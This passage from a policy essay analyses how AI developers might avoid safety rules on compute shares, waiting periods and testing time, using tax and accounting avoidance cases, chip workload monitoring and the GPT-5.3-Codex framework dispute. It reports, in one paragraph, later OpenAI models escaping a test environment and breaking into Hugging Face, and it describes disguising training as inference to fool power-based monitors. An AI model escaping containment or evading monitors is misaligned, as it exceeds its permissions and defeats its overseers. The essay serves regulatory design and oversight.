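A simpler loophole is to fill a chip quota with old chips. Suppose a law reserves 25% of a developer's chips for safety, and the developer has 80,000 current chips and 20,000 old ones that each do a fifth as much work. The developer gives the safety team all the old chips and 5,000 current ones, which is 25% of the total. But the team has the equivalent of only 9,000 current chips out of 84,000, or about 11% of the computing power. If its chips are idle half the time while all the others run constantly, it does less than 6% of the work.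 Measuring the work done would expose both problems, but a company could then run the same pointless experiment repeatedly, so auditors would still have to check a sample of the jobs.

If a law sets the minimum in money, a company can spend less than the law intends by overcharging its own safety team for computing. A company that must spend $1 billion on safety might pay $2 for an hour of chip time and charge the team $5. The team would get 200 million chip-hours instead of 500 million, and the company's real cost would be $400 million. Multinational companies can similarly shift profits between countries by overcharging their own subsidiaries. Tax authorities generally respond by requiring the price that independent companies would have agreed on, known as the arm's-length price. That price can be hard to find for a unique patent, but many companies rent out AI chips, so a regulator could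 compare the internal price with market prices.

A developer can reduce the total from which its safety share is calculated by moving work to an affiliate. Suppose a group has 100 units of compute and must use 25 for safety. If it moves 40 units of capability research to an affiliate that the law doesn't cover, the developer reports a total of 60 and must use only 15 for safety, even though the group does as much capability research as before.

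### Safety exceptions during a waiting period

Most proposed waiting periods make some exception for safety work, and a developer could use that exception to continue its capability research. Suppose a new model must wait sixty days, and the company assigns it to "alignment research", where it builds an automatic grader that catches other models cheating on programming tasks. This is useful safety work, because models that get away with cheating may learn to deceive. But a better grader also gives more accurate rewards in reinforcement learning, so the next model becomes a better programmer. When the company starts training that model on day 61, it already has the grader and has lost much less than sixty days of progress.

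Pre-registration would help a little. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that high-risk organisations register research plans with inspectors before they start. If a company later did forbidden work, either the inspectors had misjudged its plan or the company had bypassed registration, so it could not easily claim an honest mistake. But predicting where research will lead is difficult, as Scher acknowledges, and the plan for the grader would probably have passed.

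Another option, suggested by the AI Futures Project, is to allow safety research only on the compute whose results the company must publish. Competitors could then use the grader too, which would remove the company's private advantage but might speed up the industry as a whole. A law meant to slow AI research would therefore also need to limit how much compute the exception covers.

### Chinese firms at a research threshold

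The closest natural experiment comes from InnoCom, a Chinese tax programme. A firm that spent a large enough share of its sales revenue on research and development (R&D) could pay corporate income tax at 15%, instead of the standard rate of 33% before 2008 or 25% afterwards. Until 2008 the threshold was 5% of sales for every firm. The government then set it at 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Firms also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates, and pass a special audit.

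*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year between 2008 and 2011. Many firms reported R&D spending at or just above the threshold for their size group, and each group clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low rates before 2008, did not cluster until the reform took away that advantage, and then they clustered at 3%. It is hard to explain this pattern without the tax cut.

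The researchers measured the programme's effect by estimating how R&D spending would have been distributed without it. In 2011, among firms near enough to the threshold to respond, the programme raised average reported R&D by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

Some of the increase in reported R&D came from relabeling other costs. Chinese accounting rules classify R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel, so a firm could easily move costs from one heading to the other. Other administrative expenses fell suddenly at the threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Firms may also have actually cut these costs or recorded their research more accurately, but the main results barely changed when the researchers assumed that a quarter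 of the drop was genuine.

The researchers then built a model of large firms' decisions to separate real research from relabelled costs. They estimated that relabelled costs made up 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Real research still rose, by 16.4% at the median firm.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, and the relabelled share of the *increase* was probably much higher. A firm that would have spent 100 on research without the programme would spend 116.4 with the median real increase, and would report about 154 with the average rate of relabelling. Of the extra 54 reported, about 16 are real and 37 are relabelled. This illustration is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests that relabelling accounted for roughly two-thirds of the reported increase.

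If AI developers relabelled at the same average rate as the Chinese firms, a 25% safety minimum would produce safety research worth about 19% of their compute. That could still be a large improvement for a company that now spends 5%. The actual rate might be quite different, since safety and capability research are harder to tell apart than research and office equipment. AI developers would also be trying to avoid losing research capacity, whereas the Chinese firms were trying to get a tax cut.

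Invoices helped limit cheating in China. The tax authority kept records of transactions between each firm and its business partners, which made it hard to invent an expense. The researchers also found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures. But a firm could relabel a real expense without changing any invoices. Cloud bills and chip purchases could similarly confirm that an AI developer used the compute it reported, but not what it used the compute for.

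Chen and colleagues also compared the threshold with an ordinary tax credit that rewards every extra unit of R&D. The threshold programme lost 2.5% of tax revenue for each 1% increase in real research. The credit would lose about 0.15% if no firms relabelled, but 4.13% if they relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two cost the same when relabelling under the credit was about 14%. A threshold can work better when relabelling is common because the authority can concentrate its audits on the few firms that apply. An AI regulator would have this advantage under any rule, because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch.

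### Research tax credits in the United States and Britain

Section 41 of the US tax code, which sets the rules for the research credit, separates research from ordinary business spending. To qualify, a company must seek technological information and aim to develop a new or improved product, process or piece of software. At least 80% of the research activities must be part of a process of experimentation, in which the company evaluates alternatives to resolve an uncertainty. The law excludes routine quality testing and research that somebody else funds.

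Britain applies a similar test. *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, by the accountancy firm Azets, explains that a project must seek an advance in science or technology and that the company must show what uncertainties it faced. The uncertainty must be one that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve.

These tests could help a regulator reject routine work that a developer had called safety research, such as running the same benchmark every night. But they would not separate safety from capability research, because both seek technological advances and involve uncertainty. An AI law needs another test, based on the research's likely effects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach by restricting new training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically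 reduce the compute needed. It also lets an international body move the line between monitored and banned research as conditions change. The grader would be a borderline case under this test too, because someone would have to predict how much it would improve the next model.

Even the simpler British test has been hard to enforce. The blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) gives examples of bad claims, including one based on footballers' wages. According to an HMRC analysis quoted in the post, about half of all claims for 2020–21 contained at least some non-compliance.

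HMRC first estimated error and fraud for that year at £338 million, then raised the figure to £1.13 billion after auditing a random sample of claims, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). For the scheme used by small and medium-sized firms, the estimated rate of error and fraud rose from 5.5% to 24.4%. The rates have since fallen, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and HMRC's annual report for 2025–26.

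| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of relief | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% (illustrative) | Not given |

In 2023–24 the rate was still 11.1% in the small-firm scheme and 3.2% in the scheme used mainly by larger companies. HMRC attributes the improvement to changes in the law and in its own operations, particularly the requirement since 2023 that companies claim digitally and supply more information about their projects. It has also put many more staff on compliance. These changes came close together, so their separate effects are hard to judge. The latest estimate also uses a new method for large businesses' claims.

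The figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud and leave out relabelling that stays within the rules, so they don't measure avoidance directly. The jump in the first estimate is probably the most useful evidence for an AI regulator. HMRC did not know how much was wrong until it audited claims at random, including ones that looked normal.

### What chip monitoring can show about purpose

Some researchers hope to check how companies use compute by monitoring the chips. Training a model draws power in a different pattern from running a finished one (inference). During training, the chip regularly pauses its heaviest work to update the model's weights, and its power use dips recognisably.

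In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, based on 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Because the probe belongs to the inspector, an operator cannot simply falsify its readings, as it could with the chip's own sensors.

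The researchers also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to part of the model with long stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48 to 88% of the time. An extra rule that looked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28 and 69%. These are good results, but they come from one chip, and a determined company would have more time to invent disguises than the researchers did.

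*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking whether a chip is running the work its operator declared. It uses separate recordings of individual workloads on the same chip for comparison. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a different design, which records data-centre network traffic and has inspectors check a random sample of it on isolated machines. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

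Such methods would be most useful for a rule that banned training and allowed only inference. Even for that rule, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for at least one of three safeguards, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes or accounting for more than 95% of all computation. It reports no known prototype that had achieved any of them.

A safety minimum is harder to verify, because the same computation can serve either safety or capability research. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for six hours on 10,000 examples. This is safety work if the examples teach the model to refuse questions about weapons, but capability research if they teach it to solve harder programming problems. The power readings could be almost identical. The 70% minimum for outside customers has a similar problem, since a model answering a customer and a model designing its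 own successor are both doing inference. An inspector would need billing and network records to tell them apart. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore predicts that a simple split between training and inference will be insufficient against covert AI development.

Scher similarly concludes that inspectors could not enforce most realistic definitions of restricted research just by classifying what chips are doing. They would also have to examine code, training data and the content of conversations with models. An AI system could do much of this and report only suspicious findings, which would protect trade secrets, although a company might try to trick it. Scher also cites Barnett's finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. A company could hide capability research on that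 scale inside almost any safety budget.

But small experiments are not enough to build a frontier model. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail at larger scale, so a company has to test them on far more compute and eventually use them in a large training run. Scher thinks it is especially valuable to review those runs for new methods. A regulator could trace each new method back to the budget that paid for it, then compare small models trained with and without the method. If a method from the safety budget mainly made the models more capable, the regulator could stop counting the compute of the project that produced it towards the minimum.

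## Whether exact thresholds invite more avoidance than broad standards

A developer that must meet a minimum number of days, hours or chips knows exactly how little it can do and still comply. A broad standard such as "adequate time" leaves that minimum uncertain, but the uncertainty also makes the rule harder to follow. Accounting allows a comparison of the two, because its rule-makers have used both, sometimes for the same transactions. Companies also have a strong motive to avoid accounting rules. Lenders and investors look closely at a company's debts, so a company that keeps borrowing off its balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) looks safer than it is.

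### Leases just below 90%

An American accounting standard from 1976 treated a company that leased a machine as either buying it on credit or renting it. The company listed the machine and the debt on its balance sheet only if the lease counted as a purchase. A lease counted as a purchase if it met any one of four tests, two of which were numerical: the lease ran for at least 75% of the machine's useful life, or the present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the machine's fair value.

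Suppose a machine is worth $1 million and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, and the fixed payments have a present value of $910,000. The lease meets the 90% test, so the company reports $910,000 of debt. If the owner agrees to replace $20,000 of the fixed rent with a charge that depends on use, the fixed payments fall to $890,000 and the company reports none of the lease as debt. For a company with $3 million of other debt and $2 million of equity, this lowers reported debt from almost twice its equity to 1.5 times.

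In a 2005 staff report, the SEC, the US securities regulator, described leases that clustered just short of these thresholds. It said that lawyers, banks, insurers and accountants helped companies design them, and that this work had become "an industry unto itself". Robert Herz, who chaired the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, had told CFO magazine that the rules let companies keep all their leases off the balance sheet.

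The SEC's staff studied the filings of 200 companies and estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases that their balance sheets left out, more than 25 times what they owed on the leases they included. Much of the $1.25 trillion was ordinary rent, so it does not measure avoidance, and the staff did not count how many leases fell just below each threshold. They thought critics would have regarded the lease standard much more highly if companies had kept signing the kinds of leases that were common when FASB wrote it.

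FASB and its international counterpart, the IASB, issued new standards in 2016, and large companies had to apply them by 2019. Companies now list nearly all leases longer than 12 months on their balance sheets, so leases at 89% and 90% both add debt. Because the reform removed most of the reward for staying below the threshold, it is weak evidence that a vaguer threshold would have worked.

The new standards also set a threshold of 12 months. A company might try to stay within it by signing a one-year lease that it expects to renew nine times. But it must count any renewals that it is "reasonably certain" to use, so the lease's length depends partly on judgement.

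### Enron and the 3% test

Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, made heavy use of special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships with a narrow task such as holding one investment. Enron could generally avoid consolidating an entity, and so keep the entity's debts out of its own accounts, if an independent investor controlled the entity and had made a substantive investment in it. Accountants generally treated an investment equal to 3% of the entity's assets as substantive.

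SEC staff had described 3% as the minimum they would accept and said the right figure depended on the circumstances, but in practice people treated 3% as the test. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002), one speaker described 3% simply as what the accounting rules required.

One entity, Chewco, failed even that test. In 1997 it needed $383 million to buy a stake in one of Enron's investment partnerships. Barclays lent it $240 million with Enron's guarantee, and the partnership itself advanced $132 million. Outside investors had to supply the remaining 3%, about $11.5 million, but Enron could not find any. Barclays provided nearly all of it through documents that let the bank call the money a loan and Enron call it equity. The bank then required $6.6 million in cash as security, which offset part of its risk. Even if the rest counted as equity, Chewco had only $4.9 million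 at risk, or 1.3%.

When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, adding Chewco and the partnership reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million in total and increased its reported debt by more than $560 million in each of those years.

Chewco broke a rule rather than avoiding it, and the numerical threshold helped to expose the breach. Once accountants knew about the $6.6 million, they needed only arithmetic to show that Chewco had fallen short. Whether Enron controlled Chewco was a matter of judgement and remained doubtful even after a long investigation.

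The 3% test was much less useful against entities that met it. The outside investor could hold all the votes and still have nothing important to decide, because the entity's founding documents had already settled what it would do, almost entirely for its sponsor's benefit.

In 2003 FASB replaced the test with one based on who bears the risk. Ratcliffe explains in the *Journal of Accountancy* that a company had to consolidate an entity of this kind if it would absorb most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected returns. If different companies met those two conditions, the one absorbing the losses had to consolidate the entity. Dell owned 70% of a customer-finance venture but had left it out of its accounts because Dell lacked voting control. Under the new test Dell consolidated the venture, which added $55 million to its assets and liabilities.

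"Most of the expected losses" still set a threshold at 50%, and some banks avoided it by selling outside investors notes that would absorb just over half of the losses their models predicted. The banks stayed exposed to much larger losses that were unlikely according to the models. FASB changed the test again in 2009. According to EY (2024), the test now identifies the company that has both power over the entity's most important decisions and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses.

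According to a March 2010 paper for the IASB, FASB's staff were confident that the right companies were now consolidating these entities, though it was too early to be precise. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the staff were assessing their own organisation's rule only months after it took effect.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, exploited a number in the guidance to a broad standard. A repo is a short loan in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back. The bank normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and adds a debt. The bankruptcy court's examiner described a variant called Repo 105 in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010). It worked like this:

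1. Shortly before a quarter ended, Lehman handed over securities worth $105 for $100 in cash, and agreed to buy them back, usually within seven to ten days.
2. It recorded a sale. The securities left its balance sheet, and in their place it listed the $100 and a $5 asset for its right to buy them back cheaply.
3. It used the $100 to pay off other debts, so its total assets and its total debts both fell by $100.
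4. After the quarter ended, it borrowed $100 plus interest, bought the securities back and returned them to its balance sheet.

The extra collateral turned the loan into a sale. Under the accounting standard, a bank still controlled the securities if it held enough cash to pay "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. FASB explained that applying this phrase required judgement, and gave examples. Cash worth as much as 98% of the securities typically met the test, as did 102% collateral held by a securities lender, and FASB believed that other arrangements typically fell well outside it. In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over about $102 of securities for $100 of cash, so the cash covered 98% of their value. With $105 of securities, the cash covered only 95%, so Lehman concluded that it had given up control.

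The lenders did not usually ask for the extra collateral, and Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos. It could not find an American law firm to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it routed them through London, where a firm gave that opinion under English law.

| Quarter end | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
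| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Net leverage compares a bank's assets, with some exclusions, to its equity, and investors were pressing banks to reduce it. Lehman's auditor treated a change of 0.1 as large enough to matter in its papers, and Repo 105 lowered the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9. Lehman also exceeded its own $25 billion limit on these deals by about $25 billion at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008.

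Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to claim that Lehman's reports misled investors, because Lehman had told them nothing about the deals. He did not decide whether Lehman had complied with the accounting standard. The claim rested on a broad duty of disclosure and would survive even if Lehman's reading of the 98% and 102% figures was right.

In 2011 FASB dropped the collateral condition that Lehman had exploited. If a bank must buy back the same or very similar securities at a fixed price before they mature, it now generally records a loan, however much collateral it hands over. If FASB had instead moved the threshold to 110%, banks could have avoided it by offering 111%.

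### Evidence from auditors and finance managers

These cases suggest that exact thresholds attract avoidance, but the sample is biased because people remember the rules that failed spectacularly. The cases also don't clearly separate rules from standards, since the 3% and the 102% were both illustrations of broader tests. Lehman's staff believed that by late 2007 their bank was the only large investment bank still using such deals, although its rivals worked under the same guidance.

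Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe clients' attempts to manage their reported earnings, and received 515 examples. Managers tended to design transactions around a standard when it was precise and to rely on favourable judgements when it was imprecise. The auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the manager had matched the method to the standard in this way.

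Under vague standards, managers therefore still manipulated the figures, but in different ways. The survey can't show which type of standard produces more manipulation overall, because it includes only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered. It does give a good idea of what to expect from a standard like "adequate time". Instead of relying on an early checkpoint or idle days, a developer could write a well-argued memo explaining why nine days were enough.

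Experiments can compare exact thresholds and broad standards more directly by giving people the same transaction under different rules. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis ran two experiments in which experienced finance managers decided whether to keep a lease off the balance sheet, the more aggressive treatment. Managers with a less precise standard were less likely to do so. Part of the reason seems to be that managers who can't point to a number worry more about having to defend the decision to a regulator or a court.

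But in another experiment with financial managers, Jamal and Tan (2010) found that a broader standard improved reporting only when the managers expected an auditor who also cared about the principle behind the standard (*Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type in Constraining Financial Managers' Aggressive Reporting*).

In both experiments, people said what they would do about a hypothetical lease, without months of advice from lawyers and bankers, so the results probably understate how well companies learn to exploit either kind of rule. The results suggest that broad standards plausibly deter avoidance when someone competent is likely to challenge the outcome, but give little reason to expect deterrence otherwise.

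### Why numbers come back

For some years, a new AI regulator may not be competent enough to challenge a developer's judgment about testing time. If it cannot explain why nine days were too few, the developer can stop at nine under an "adequate time" standard. A sixty-day rule would at least let the regulator reject nine days without understanding the tests.

Broad standards also make companies harder to compare. Two firms with identical leases could in good faith interpret "substantially all" differently and report different debts. Similarly, one AI company might test for 20 days and its rival for 50, and the regulator might struggle to explain why both had complied.

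The people who apply a standard often ask for numbers. The SEC's staff blamed much of the complexity of American accounting on requests for guidance from companies and auditors, exceptions that companies had asked for, and fear of lawsuits over judgements. If an investor sues, an auditor who approved a lease at 89% can point to the rule, while one who approved it as less than "substantially all" has to defend a personal opinion.

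Numerical thresholds can therefore return even after a rule-maker removes them. The 2016 American lease standard replaced the 75% and 90% tests with "major part" and "substantially all". FASB then said in its guidance that one reasonable approach was to read those phrases as 75% and 90%. Accountants still use the old thresholds, though they matter much less now because they mainly affect how a company spreads the cost of a lease over time.

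The EU code's "at least 20 business days" is also only an illustration, but it would become the rule in practice if the AI Office accepted 20 days for a few new and difficult models.

### Sixty days as a minimum that does not prove compliance

A law can include a number and still limit how much protection the number gives. The table shows four ways to do this with a sixty-day figure.

| Role of the 60 days | A developer that tests for 40 days | A developer that tests for 60 days | Closest accounting example |
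|---|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | Breaks the law | Complies | 90% lease test |
| Presumption | Must show that 40 days were enough | Complies unless the regulator shows otherwise | 20% shareholding |
| Illustration of "adequate time" | May comply | Probably complies | 98% and 102% collateral |
| Minimum that does not prove compliance | Breaks the law | Must also have given enough time for this model | 10% equity |

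Treating a threshold as a presumption leaves much of the incentive to avoid it in place. American accountants presume that a company with at least 20% of another company's voting shares has significant influence over it, and the owner then has to report its share of the other company's profits or losses. Evidence can overturn the presumption, and SEC staff have said that they see no substantive difference between 19.9% and 20%. Yet in one sample of companies' investments, an unusually large share were at or near 20%.

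The last option combines a rule with a standard, as FASB did for special purpose entities after Enron. An entity generally needed equity of at least 10% of its assets to count as able to finance itself, but according to Ratcliffe the figure was "not a safe harbor". An entity with 12% equity still had to show that its equity could cover its expected losses.

A testing law could say:

1. A developer must not use a model until testers have had at least 60 counted days with it.
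2. Completing 60 days does not by itself prove compliance. The developer must also have given testers enough time to finish the tests in its plan and to investigate any dangerous ability they found.
3. If the regulator or an independent tester thinks the time was too short, it must name the unfinished work by day 60. The regulator may then extend the period by up to 30 days at a time.

Suppose testers discover on day 52 that a model can find serious flaws in banking software, and need three more weeks to learn how reliably it does so. A sixty-day rule alone would let the developer start using the model on day 60. If the rule required only "adequate time", the developer might have planned just 25 days of testing and never made the discovery. A rule that combines the two requirements would keep testing going long enough to make the discovery, then extend it to about day 73.

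It would also deal with the company that named its 1 March checkpoint as the model, even if the law had no separate rule about versions. The company could claim all sixty days, but it would have to explain why five days with the finished version were enough, whatever its reason for choosing 1 March.

Paragraph 3 partly addresses the worry about official discretion, because a regulator that had to name a specific test would find it harder to delay a disfavoured company on vague grounds. The regulator could still invent a reason, so the developer should be able to appeal quickly. Testers who wanted more time could also keep finding new questions, so the law might need to cap the number of extensions.

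Developers will still ask the regulator for numbers, and refusing to give them any guidance would be unfair. The regulator could publish worked cases that describe the model, the tests and the findings, including some in which 70 days were too few. Developers could learn from these cases but couldn't treat any one figure as the answer.

Combining a rule with a standard costs more than using a rule alone. In the invented example based on Kaplow's theory, 35 decisions a year cost 75 units under a rule and 150 under a standard. Creating both and applying both to every model would cost 225 units (40 + 10 to create them, then 35 × 5 to apply them). If the regulator checked the sixty days for every model but examined adequacy for only seven, the total would be 113 units (50 + 35 × 1 + 7 × 4).

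Checking only some models saves money, but developers will notice which ones the regulator examines. If the regulator rarely looks beyond day 60, developers will plan for 60 days and ignore the rest of the law. The 3% outside equity threshold that Enron relied on was also supposed to be a minimum, with more required where the facts called for it.

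## Detecting avoidance in time and making it costly

A regulator that looks closely at only a few models needs other ways to detect avoidance quickly. The IRS generally has three years to reassess a return, longer in cases of fraud, and can then collect the tax with interest. But if a company skips testing before it starts using a model, an AI regulator cannot restore that testing later.

Tools that work mainly by recovering money are therefore less useful to AI regulators than to tax authorities. AI regulators should rely more on tools that expose a scheme before anyone uses it, or that take away the time a company gained by using it.

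### Reporting schemes before using them

Britain has required promoters to report certain tax avoidance schemes since 2004. Under the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules, a promoter generally has five days after offering a scheme to tell HMRC, the tax authority, how it works. The duty depends on whether the scheme has hallmarks, which are warning signs such as a fee linked to the tax saved. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which clients put on their tax returns.

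In the United States, taxpayers must describe a "reportable transaction" on a form filed with their tax return. A company that hides one the IRS has listed as abusive can owe a penalty of up to $200,000, and the IRS keeps its right to reassess that transaction. The EU's DAC6 rules generally give advisers or taxpayers 30 days to report. The British timing would suit AI rules best, because HMRC can learn of a scheme before the first client files a return.

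The National Audit Office found in 2012 that DOTAS, Britain's rules requiring early disclosure of tax avoidance schemes, had helped the government change the law and had deterred some avoidance. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. In 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users of disclosed schemes within 90 days, even while the dispute continued. This removed much of the benefit of prolonging a dispute and brought in more than £3 billion in the first few years.

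A reporting duty also works badly if it applies only when the company itself has doubts. Since 2010, large American companies have had to tell the IRS about uncertain tax positions for which they set money aside in their accounts. Erin Towery, an accounting researcher, found in a 2017 study that companies responded by setting aside less money but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some apparently avoided the disclosure while keeping the tax position.

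An AI law should therefore list facts that trigger a report, whatever the developer thinks of its own case. The developer might have to report 20 business days before relying on any of these:

1. A testing period that starts before post-training ends.
2. Days counted towards the minimum when outside testers had no access.
3. An exemption for a "similar" model that scores higher than the tested one.
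4. A reading of the developer's own safety framework that leaves out a safeguard the framework lists.

The regulator would need clear power to add to this list quickly. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court set aside a 2007 notice that had listed a type of employee benefit scheme, because the IRS had skipped public consultation. A statute could let the AI regulator add an item immediately, for six months, while it consulted the public.

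### Getting an answer in advance

A developer that reports an unusual reading of a rule will want to know whether the regulator accepts it. American taxpayers can pay the IRS for a private letter ruling on how it will treat a planned transaction. The ruling protects only that taxpayer, and only if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. Rulings often take months. Even the fast-track procedure for some corporate transactions aims for 12 weeks, which is longer than the median gap between frontier releases. An AI regulator would have to answer in perhaps 10 business days, which is realistic only because there are so few frontier developers.

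Private rulings can also hide favours. Ireland gave Apple two rulings, in 1991 and 2007, that greatly reduced its taxable profits there. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the rulings were illegal state aid and that Ireland had to recover about €13 billion. An AI regulator should publish its rulings promptly, with technical secrets removed, so that competitors can object or ask for the same treatment. If the regulator missed its deadline for a ruling, the developer could go ahead without risking a fine, but the regulator could still order the developer to stop later.

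### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous abilities to the safeguards they require. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a disagreement about OpenAI's wording became one about whether the company had broken the law.

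The disputed passage is a table in the version that OpenAI published in April 2025, which lists the risks of each ability in one column and the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no other condition. The risk column says that a model able to get round OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction).

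The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on the safeguards column. It said that a High rating alone required the protections, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the protections were required only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that the company was "confident" of complying with SB 53.

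OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning. It also said that the company's monitoring of internal use was retrospective and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to defeat the company's controls. But the Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. If OpenAI meant to make the safeguards conditional, it should have said so in the safeguards column. Another table calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is High in any tracked category, although that line appears under long-range autonomy and may apply only to models that have it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not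 think the documents were ambiguous, and the blog post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* also describes them as unambiguous.

OpenAI relied on purpose to narrow a commitment it had written itself, whereas the government in *Gregory* relied on a law's purpose to defeat a literal reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have used its narrower reading if it had published it before the release. If companies had to report such readings 20 business days before a release, the dispute would have begun in early January.

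SB 53 is weak on this point because it gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the change and a justification. The developer could apparently drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The law should require publication before a change takes effect.

Companies can also write undemanding frameworks from the start. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's tracking, says that Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Its more detailed policy remained voluntary. A law that penalises only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, so it also needs to set minimum content for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would.

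In July, two later OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident would make the same defence much harder to use for these newer models, though it doesn't establish what the February model could do.

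In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had published a new framework in May to meet the legal requirements, promising to give each model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Its next three major releases had no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and described its older framework as the foundation of its approach. A missing tier is easier to prove than a missing safeguard because anyone can check the report for it.

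### Who has to prove the facts

The February dispute might have depended on who had the burden of proof. OpenAI said in its system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Without one, California would probably fail if it had to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and OpenAI would probably fail if it had to prove that the model lacked it. OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity, treating the model as High capability because it could not rule that out.

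American taxpayers generally have to prove their deductions, because they have the records. That is why James Moss could not count rental work he had not documented. Since 1998, the burden of proof can move to the IRS if a taxpayer produces credible evidence, has kept the required records and cooperated.

An AI law could follow the same pattern. A developer would have to prove each day of testing, and any day without adequate records would not count. If the developer had kept complete logs and given the regulator access, the regulator would have to disprove the developer's account. The regulator should always have to prove an improper purpose before imposing a fine, since a developer cannot easily prove that it had none.

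### Logs and signatures

A burden of proof based on records is useful only if the developer cannot rewrite them later. Hashes can make changes visible:

1. At the end of each day, the developer's software collects the records of new checkpoints, testers' access and other uses of the model.
2. It computes a hash of those records combined with the previous day's hash.
3. The developer sends the new hash to the regulator, which learns nothing confidential from it.

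The company in the earlier example might have started using its model on 10 April and altered the logs to hide it. If it had changed the 10 April entry in May, that day's hash and every later one would no longer match those the regulator held. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the company made it, or a use it never logged. To find those, the regulator would need to compare the logs with computing records, or hear from embedded evaluators or others inside the company.

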